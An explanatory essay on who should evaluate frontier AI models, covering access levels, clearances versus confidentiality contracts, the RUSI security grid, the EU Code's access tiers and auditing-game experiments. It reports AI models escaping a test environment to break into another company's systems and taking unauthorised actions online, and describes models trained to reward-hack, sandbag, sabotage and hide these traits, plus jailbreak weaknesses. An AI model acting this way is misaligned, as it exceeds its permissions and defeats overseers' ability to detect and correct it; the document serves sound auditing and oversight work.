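# Who should examine frontier AI models: cleared government evaluators or a wide research community

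## Who examines frontier models, and what they are allowed to see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build these models and keep most of the inner workings private. Outsiders who want to know whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, or whether it treats some users worse than others, depend to some degree on the company for access. So far the companies have given the deepest access to a few government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and to a small number of nonprofits and firms under contract. A much larger community of academics, journalists and civil society groups works mainly with what the public can use. People who fear leaks tend to favour limiting access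 to a few examiners, while people who distrust findings that nobody can check tend to want many more.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), an early case for deep access, uses the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user's views. An examiner can test for this simply by asking the model a hundred policy questions twice, once as a user who claims to be conservative and once as a user who claims to be liberal, and counting how often the answer changes. If it changes much more often than when the same user asks twice, the model is sycophantic on those questions. If it never changes, the examiner has learned less, because a different hundred questions might have revealed sycophancy. Without further assumptions, no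 finite number of queries can rule out a fault.

The companies run many such tests themselves, with better access than anyone else has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with relying on these tests: developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems, and they are under commercial pressure to release. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Outside evaluators at UK AISI and CAISI have found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

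Publishing everything would also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company withholds some material because it would help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. The commercial reason is obviously convenient for Anthropic. The concern about malicious actors is harder to dismiss, and it leaves a choice between taking the company's word and sending someone in to examine the material.

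### The ladder of access

The lowest level of access is the public product, such as a chatbot. Examiners at this level use the model as customers do, subject to the company's hidden instructions, filters and usage limits. They can find a sycophantic answer in a few conversations, but from those alone they cannot determine how common such answers are, or whether they come from the model itself or from what the company has added around it.

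With access through a programming interface (API), examiners can set the model's instructions and use their own software to send it thousands of questions. They can measure how often a behavior occurs and test the effect of changing a single word. Some companies also give examiners API access to an unreleased version, or show them the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the chain of thought helps distinguish a real lack of ability from a refusal or a merely apparent failure.

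The next level of access is to output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and then picks one, and an examiner who has only the text sees only the picks. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a thousand tries would miss it about nine times in ten, and the examiner would need roughly 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. An examiner who has the probabilities can multiply those of the successive fragments to get the likelihood of that exact answer without waiting for the model to produce it. In the sycophancy test, the examiner can see the probability that the model supports a policy drop from 90 to 60 per cent, even though its most likely answer stays the same.

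Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the examiner chooses. Developers train models to withhold harmful abilities, but Casper and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo nearly all of that training. Fine-tuning can therefore expose abilities that ordinary questioning misses. If no harmful ability appears, the result is ambiguous, because the examiner may have trained the model badly.

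The company can remove much of that doubt by supplying a version with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI let a panel of experts use such a model to try biological scenarios they had devised. Examiners can also find out which layer of protection is blocking harmful answers if the company lets them switch off the filters around a model.

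Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Casper and colleagues argue that if a classifier reading the activations could not tell whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against political sycophancy than many answers that showed none. But a capable model's activations will almost always encode something the user has plainly stated, so the more useful experiment is probably to alter the activations that represent the user's politics and see whether the answer changes. Evaluators who can only ask the model questions cannot run this experiment.

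Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Examiners with access to the weights can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output, and use them to search automatically for inputs that make the model fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) and then worked on the closed models. A researcher with a copy of the weights can also rerun a test on exactly the same model years later, after the company has retired it. The main worry about sharing weights is theft, so Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which the examiner runs any analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

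An examiner who has a model's weights still needs the training data to tell reliably where a behaviour came from. The data can also show whether the model was trained on the test questions, in which case a high score may reflect only recall.

Evaluators can learn from a company's internal documents and staff what the company knew, what it decided, and how it uses its models in-house. In the summer of 2026, two outside groups, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a US nonprofit) and Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluation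 itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest.

Examiners with a high level of access do not always have the lower levels too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators worked on site at OpenAI for six days but could not query the model involved.

Researchers usually sort these forms of access into black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internal signals, such as output probabilities) and white-box (weights and internal activations). Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and other context. They classify fine-tuning as white-box, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, so the term "grey-box access" means little without a list of the methods included.

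Not every question requires the fullest access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that the access they needed varied greatly with their field. Inputs and outputs may be enough to assess unlawful discrimination, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observed in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), while judging the damage from malign use may take far more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access more strongly, treating it as the minimum needed for any informative audit because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, whatever is inside it. That argument is reasonable for faults that show up in the outputs examiners think to collect, but weaker for the rare or hidden faults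 that Casper and colleagues care about.

### Four kinds of examiner

The companies themselves see everything and test first. They also decide, in most cases, who comes next.

Government bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI can use cleared evaluators, people the state has vetted to handle secret information. These evaluators can use that information to ask a model about things that public tests are not allowed to contain.

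Nonprofits and firms such as METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture examine models under contract, on terms that each AI company sets or negotiates. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the findings; some assessors decline the money. Since March 2026 a few such organisations have supplied embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The first visits lasted only days or weeks. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

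Academics and civil society groups mostly have broad access, meaning access open to many people with little or no vetting, through public products, ordinary APIs and open-weight models. Their great advantage is that they need no invitation, but they run legal risks. NTIA listed breach of contract and copyright claims among the dangers facing researchers, and several people who wrote to the agency asked for a legal safe harbour.

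### Clearances and confidentiality agreements

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust a person with secret information up to a certain level. The holder still needs a work-related reason to see any particular secret. In the United States, the holder signs an agreement with the government that binds them for life unless it releases them in writing, and disclosing classified information can be a crime. In the United Kingdom, the Official Secrets Act 1989 can make disclosure a crime even if the person never signed anything.

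A confidentiality agreement is a private contract with the company, which can sue over a breach or end the organisation's access. Losing access may do more harm than a lawsuit to an organisation that depends on it. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. One requires the company's written approval before any publication and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another lifts the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish academic work based on the publicly available version of the technology. That permission does not cover versions that are never released to the public, such as a helpful-only model.

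The government controls whether classified information can be published, while the company controls the release of information covered by a confidentiality contract. A cleared scientist who tests a model with secret weapons knowledge cannot publish the questions, even if the company agrees. A contractor who learns how a company monitors its models needs the company's consent to publish, though the information may be nothing a government would classify. A government tester can be under both restrictions at once. Another cleared expert can in principle check a classified result, but checking a result obtained under contract requires the company's agreement. A clearance does not show that its holder is independent of the company or good at testing AI.

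Contracted evaluators may also set their own secrecy rules. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed.

### Few examiners or many

The best argument for limiting deep access to a few examiners is that the access itself is dangerous. Nobody can recall stolen weights, a helpful-only model will assist anyone who reaches it, and a precise account of how to defeat a safeguard also tells others how to do it. Some tests also require secret knowledge. An examiner can't grade a model's answer about nuclear weapon design without knowing the right answer. Each additional person with such access might leak information or be hacked. This argument is strongest for hazardous knowledge and copies of the weights. It is weaker for analysis of activations through a controlled interface, where Casper and colleagues think safeguards could reduce the risk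 of leaks to about the level posed by a company's own employees.

The best argument for spreading access is that nobody knows in advance which questions matter, and a small group will tend to ask similar ones. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) criticise current plans for independent verification for concentrating on catastrophic risks and on the model itself, and neglecting everyday harms in the places where people use AI. Wider access also matters because if only one body can produce a finding, nobody else can correct it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit several organisations and to let them report where their conclusions differ. However, if examiners see only a model's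 outputs, adding more of them won't reveal problems that the outputs don't show.

### Four variables and six questions

Much of the debate conflates four things that can vary separately: how deep the access goes, how many examiners have it, how independent they are, and how freely they can publish. Anyone can examine the weights of an open-weight model and publish the findings without permission. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave one nonprofit, METR, access to their most capable internal models and then approved what it could disclose. Official evaluators do not always get deep access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint test by national AI safety institutes in which Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United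 Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

The security argument is narrower than it looks when these variables are considered separately. It supports limiting the depth of access, the number of examiners, and the publication of hazardous details. It doesn't justify letting a company pick its own examiner or veto an embarrassing paragraph. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects remedies such as pooled funding for audits, lists of auditors that a regulator manages and rotates, and a legal right to publish critical findings, none of which would require giving more people access to the weights.

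Six questions bring out the differences between one arrangement and another:

1. Who got access? The count matters as well as the name. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, consisted of one person for three weeks.
2. Who chose them? A legal duty to have an auditor does not settle this. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but under the law's text, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote, the developer itself retains the auditor.
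3. What did they see? This covers the rung of the ladder, the version of the model and the time allowed, as well as anything the company refused.
4. What did they publish, and did the company hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from the public report?
5. Who could check it? Reproduction means repeating the analysis on the same model and data. Replication means testing the same claim with new data or methods, which may be possible even when the original material stays secret.
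6. What changed as a result? The answer might be a repaired safeguard, a delayed release, a new law or nothing at all.

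## The security case for few evaluators: the RUSI framework and the EU code's access levels

The security case for a short list of evaluators is that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose that each person with sensitive access has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking something, losing a laptop or having an account stolen, and that these events are independent. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is just under 10 per cent with ten people and 63 per cent with a hundred. The 1 per cent is invented, but any figure above zero gives the same pattern. Extra devices and copies of the weights raise the risk in the same way.

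More evaluators will also produce more hazardous documents, such as transcripts in which a model discusses a particular pathogen, and strangers are hard to vet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in that view, but attackers do target evaluators. METR reported a stolen API key in March 2026 and, in May, sustained probing by hackers who may have wanted frontier model access, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

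A security clearance makes a government tester less likely to be disloyal, but it does little to prevent accidents in badly designed tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its cyber safeguards.

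### The RUSI matrix

The most detailed account of these risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on separate consultations. The 39 experts who took part came from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Google supported the project. The paper covers only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, so it can't show that government evaluators would be any safer.

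The framework's main component is a grid that sets kinds of access against kinds of risk. The access ranges from sending queries, through reading or altering a model's internals, to reaching the servers it runs on. Seven columns cover security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the company built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. Another column covers weaponisation, the real-world harm that may follow. A cell is rated "high" if the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" if the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" if the access contributes only indirectly.

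Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when an evaluator has read access to a model's internals. An evaluator who can read the weights can copy them, while a thief without that access would have to break into the company, so the rating fits the definition. But the same row also covers activations and architecture. An evaluator who studies activations through an interface, while the weights stay on the company's servers, has no file to copy. The company can also cap how much data leaves. If the cap were one gigabyte a day, directly copying a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take almost three years. The high rating therefore makes much less sense for activations and architecture than for weights.

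The cell for query access and safeguard bypass is also rated high, although querying is the shallowest form of access. The paper lists two weaknesses that an attacker can exploit this way. One is competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a request comes in a form that the model understands but its safety training never covered, such as an obscure cipher. An attacker can find both by trial and error, watching which requests the model refuses. Once a model is on sale, however, every customer can do the same, so keeping a university group from querying it would protect almost nothing.

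This second cell shows a limit of the whole grid. The ratings measure how much an attack depends on a kind of access, but not how likely an evaluator is to attempt the attack, or how much one more evaluator adds to the risk from everyone who already has that access. A company needs this information to decide whether to admit an eleventh evaluator.

The ratings also rest mainly on judgement. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and note that their examples do not necessarily involve evaluators. Only one of the real incidents they describe began with research access. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is good evidence against giving researchers copies of a model, but much weaker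 evidence against letting them work through an interface. The other incidents include an alleged theft of trade secrets by a Google employee and OpenAI's complaint that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used mass queries to train a rival model.

Across the grid, permission to alter a model's internals carries the most risk, because an attacker could plant a hidden fault or remove a safeguard. Querying the model and seeing evaluation results carry the least. Stolen credentials and lingering access make every other risk worse. The paper found no shared international standard for granting, monitoring or revoking access, and companies decide case by case. The problem is worst for people who can reach the servers, whose access Hurel and colleagues describe as "hardest to detect and revoke". Their remedies are mostly ordinary security work: credentials that expire automatically, logs of each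 session, checklists for ending a project and searches for dormant accounts. These would work for fifty evaluators as well as for five, but they need staff to carry them out.

The leading recommendation in RUSI's summary of the paper is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. According to *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, participants at a RUSI event in May 2026 went further and wanted deeper access, in proportion to the purpose and the risk. They thought API access was no longer enough for the most advanced models, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

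### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with parts of the EU AI Act that cover general-purpose AI (GPAI). Its safety and security chapter concerns only models that pose "systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier. The drafting chairs assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

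Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the Code must have independent external evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. It must also know the field, have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company must give the evaluator adequate access, information, time and resources. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

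There are two exceptions. A company can skip the external test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed, or one that was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must see no materially different way for it to cause harm. The second exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It can still release the model, but must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because the company runs the search and makes the appointment, it could avoid the external test by making little effort to find evaluators.

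After release, the company's duties tend to widen access. It must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it must publish its criteria for choosing them. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving user data alone and reporting flaws responsibly. It also can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The "similarly safe" exception also applies here.

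The Code's security rules are narrower than the general case for secrecy. They require companies to keep a register of every copy of an unreleased model's weights, to review at least every six months who can reach them, and to run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access. They also call for limiting how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, but they set no similar limit on evaluators who send queries. Companies don't have to follow the security rules for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

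The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). Martino Lena objects that companies still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. More access would help the Commission see those decisions, but would not by itself make companies accountable for them.

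### Three levels of "appropriate" access

The Code provides for evaluators to have access "as appropriate", which is open to interpretation. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues match each of these three standards to an access level (AL). Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

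| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics left out of training, details of safeguards, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, filter responses | AL1 plus the methods behind the company's tests and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
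| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, advanced fine-tuning and the filters themselves | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 might suit a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 is for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results.

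Charnock and colleagues propose heavier precautions as access deepens, though they do not give each level a separate security checklist. They consider black-box querying compatible with strong security. For AL2, they propose API access, sealed computing environments, confidentiality agreements and a division of duties so that no one person sees everything. For white-box work, they propose keeping the weights on the company's servers or bringing the evaluator on site. Accounts should expire and give access only to what the evaluator needs, and logs should record what each person did. Evaluators would examine the most sensitive details of the safeguards in a monitored environment.

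They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. That is plausible, since companies have offered several elements of it before. AL3 was more speculative because, as far as they knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code is unofficial, and a regulator could reasonably be stricter. The Code lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators should get where appropriate, but Charnock and colleagues reserve both for AL3. They accept that the text is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

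The levels also measure depth of access, which is not the same as danger. AL1 includes a helpful-only model with its filters switched off, which an evaluator with bad intentions could ask for help with a cyberattack without seeing any activations. An evaluator at AL2 who only looks at output probabilities on an ordinary version of the model is much less of a threat to the public.

### Security reasons and commercial reasons

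As a rough test, the reason for restricting material is security if criminals or a hostile state could use a leak to hurt other people, and commercial if the company would only lose an advantage or look bad. Companies are entitled to commercial secrets, but protecting them does not justify requiring a national security clearance.

Both papers blur the line between security and commercial interests. Hurel and colleagues list competitors alongside state-sponsored hackers as potential model thieves, and a single rating covers both. Charnock and colleagues' security risks of access include damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour by its model became public. I think making such behaviour public is a large part of the point of outside evaluation.

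The case for limiting access to a few evaluators is clearest for copies of the weights, and most evaluations don't need a copy outside the company's servers. Access to helpful-only models and detailed accounts of how to defeat a safeguard should also be restricted to a list of evaluators, even when they can use the model only through a chat window. With chat access, the company can at least monitor queries and cut someone off.

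Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Hurel and colleagues rate write access as the riskiest kind partly because tampering could affect every later user. That danger mostly goes away if the evaluator alters a separate copy on the company's servers and the company then deletes it. The evaluator could still train the copy to do harm and use it before then. Companies already accept a version of this risk from customers. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that users could fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. But evaluators may need to train on harmful examples that a company would not accept from a customer.

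The case for restricting output probabilities looks mainly commercial. An outsider may be able to use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design, which would interest a rival far more than a terrorist. OpenAI once published instructions for customers on how to use these probabilities. Activations and gradients are more sensitive, because they can help an attacker craft jailbreaks or reconstruct parts of the model. That risk justifies screening, logging and limits on output, but it does not obviously justify confining the work to government staff.

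The RUSI grid rates training data and methods as highly valuable for reconstructing a model's capabilities. Most of that value is commercial, and companies also worry that an evaluator who works for several of them could carry know-how from one to another. But knowing how a model was trained could also help a reckless developer build a dangerous one, so the public has some interest in keeping this information secret too.

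Limits on evaluation time have the weakest security rationale of the restrictions. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the Code. UK AISI is a government body, so distrust of outsiders can't be the whole explanation. Charnock and colleagues point to release schedules and the staff time needed to supervise an evaluation. Longer access does give a dishonest evaluator more time to extract information, but a company that trusts someone with a model for five days has already taken most of the risk.

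### Extending the vetting to academics

If the worry is about giving strangers access, one way to address it is to vet them, and people don't need to work for a government to pass a background check. Four companies gave METR, a nonprofit, access that even covered how they use their models in-house, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI also vets cybersecurity researchers and gives them more permissive models, through a programme that Hurel and colleagues discuss. The programme covers only cybersecurity, but it shows that a company can screen outsiders.

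The Code's criteria would admit many academics, because a doctorate or peer-reviewed work relevant to the risk counts as evidence of expertise. A think tank called interface has proposed that the AI Office accredit a network of assessors after checking their competence, independence and integrity. A university laboratory could then apply once and show its accreditation to every company, instead of negotiating with each from scratch. Charnock and colleagues write that personnel screening, escorts and on-site reading rooms are routine security measures in other industries.

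Even when evaluators are vetted, the risk of a leak grows with their number. In the example at the start of this section, a hundred people would be as safe as the original ten only if vetting cut each person's risk from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Background checks alone are unlikely to achieve that, since they don't prevent careless mistakes such as a wrong click. A more promising approach is to limit what any one leak can expose, by keeping the weights on the company's servers and giving each evaluator only the access that the question needs. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time, though a year later METR had an evaluator working inside Anthropic.

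Cost is harder to overcome. A small university group may have the right expertise but no security staff, and the Code requires evaluators to have proper information security before they start. Unless someone pays for shared facilities, the academics who pass vetting will tend to come from rich institutions. They will also have to sign the same confidentiality terms as other evaluators, so vetting them would do more to widen the range of questions evaluators ask than to help outsiders check the results.

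## How much deep access buys: experiments that vary what an auditor can see

To measure how much deep access helps auditors, researchers need a model whose flaws they already know. They usually plant a flaw themselves and see which auditors find it without being told what it is. Researchers call this an auditing game. If the auditors differ only in what they can see of the model, the results show how much the extra access helped.

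### One game with four teams

The best-known game appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, who gave a language model the hidden objective of reward hacking. Developers often train models with an automatic scorer that rates each answer, and a reward-hacking model tries to get high scores, even by exploiting the scorer's mistakes, instead of helping the user. The researchers planted the objective partly by training the model on synthetic documents, and then trained it to conceal the objective. The objective still showed in the model's behavior. For example, an AI auditor later noticed that the model recommended bottled water too often.

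Three of the four human teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The winners could use the model's weights and training data, while the losing team had only API access, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

This evidence for deep access depends on the failure of one team. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it would be the API-only team. That team may also have been less skilled, or may have followed a bad lead. The winners had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which of the two mattered, and a company might be willing to share only one.

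The researchers could not repeat the game with the same people, who now knew the answer. Recruiting enough new experts for meaningful statistics is close to impossible, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. An agent with chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools (software that translates a model's internal activations into something readable) found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the training data were key to finding the objective, which supports the case for deep access, at least for this objective. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may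 be unrepresentative.

### Larger games with AI auditors

*AuditBench* is a much larger successor. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

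The auditor won 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to activations. It used a second AI model to write a varied batch of raw text for the target to continue. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

Tools that read or altered activations did worse. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained harder not to confess. One reason is that the auditor chased false leads. For instance, when a tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, the target often admitted to faults it did not have.

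These results favour giving outsiders an API that allows more control than an ordinary chatbot does. The best tools used only the model's outputs, but they required the auditor to remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer, which a chatbot's customers usually can't do. The results also depend on the auditor's skill. The auditor here, Claude Haiku 4.5, was far from the strongest model available by the end of 2026, and a better one might learn more from the activations.

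Two smaller exercises suggest that concealment makes auditing much harder. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and cleared two harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem, in which some models concealed their abilities during tests and the makers of all five models were trying to fool the auditors. A team that could read activations classified one of the five correctly, and two when it could also train the models. Each exercise involved only five models, so neither gives a reliable success rate, but the second shows that auditors can have deep access and still fail.

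Queries alone may be almost enough to audit small prediction models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that use 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict how the patient will fare. An AI auditor that could only send queries found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The researchers also let the auditor use the weights of two unflawed neural networks. Its description then reproduced 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' output, compared with 94.7 per cent from queries alone. Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), had a similar result with simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights.

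But Liu and Yang's result is only weak evidence about frontier models. An auditor can explore a model with 25 inputs quite thoroughly, which is much harder with a chatbot that accepts any text. Liu and Yang also told auditors which three kinds of problem to look for, whereas with a frontier model, perhaps nobody knows what kind of flaw to expect.

All of these games are limited by their use of planted flaws. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily auditors can read a planted behaviour from inside depends strongly on how the researchers trained it in. This could make deep access look either more or less valuable than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would exaggerate that value. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that such training can damage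 a model's general abilities. When they retrained 80 models by a gentler method, the models whose abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with one interpretability tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether the benefits of these tools carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

In the games, a clumsy auditor can waste good access. Goyal and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using a very simple auditor: a "probe", meaning a small neural network that they trained to do one audit task. They varied three resources:

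- Access starts with the model's answer, adds output probabilities or the raw score behind the answer, and then adds the activations of the hidden layers (the successive stages of computation inside the model), beginning with the layer nearest the output.
- Data is the number of queries to the model.
- Compute is the size of the probe, measured by how many numbers it learns in training.

For each combination of the three, they trained 64 probes, varying the data and the random starting points, and scored each probe on cases it had not seen. They then drew level curves, each connecting combinations that give the same audit quality. If a curve links deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. If the curve runs parallel to the data axis, more queries don't help.

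**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate how much more often a classifier says yes to one group than to another:

gap = |share of yes answers in group A − share of yes answers in group B|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs. Deeper access reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. The small benefit from deeper access makes sense, because the gap is defined by the outputs. Someone who just counts answers also needs many queries. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of the gap can be as high as 10 percentage points, and halving it takes 200 per group.

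**Manipulated answers.** The developer runs the model on a different input and reports the result as the answer to the auditor's query. A lender might do this to hide a discriminatory refusal. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

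With only the model's answer, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. Access was decisive, but the gains add up to an average score of only about 0.69, which is far from reliable. (The average includes probes with very little data.)

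The cheating developer in this experiment also hands over the true activations for the wrong input, which exposes the cheating. A real developer that controls the interface could try to fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than flipping an answer, but any arrangement that keeps the weights on the company's servers has this weakness.

In the last task, the probe had to detect lies told by four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The models answered simple true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

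Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data partly made up for a lack of access to hidden layers. With 3,000 example transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

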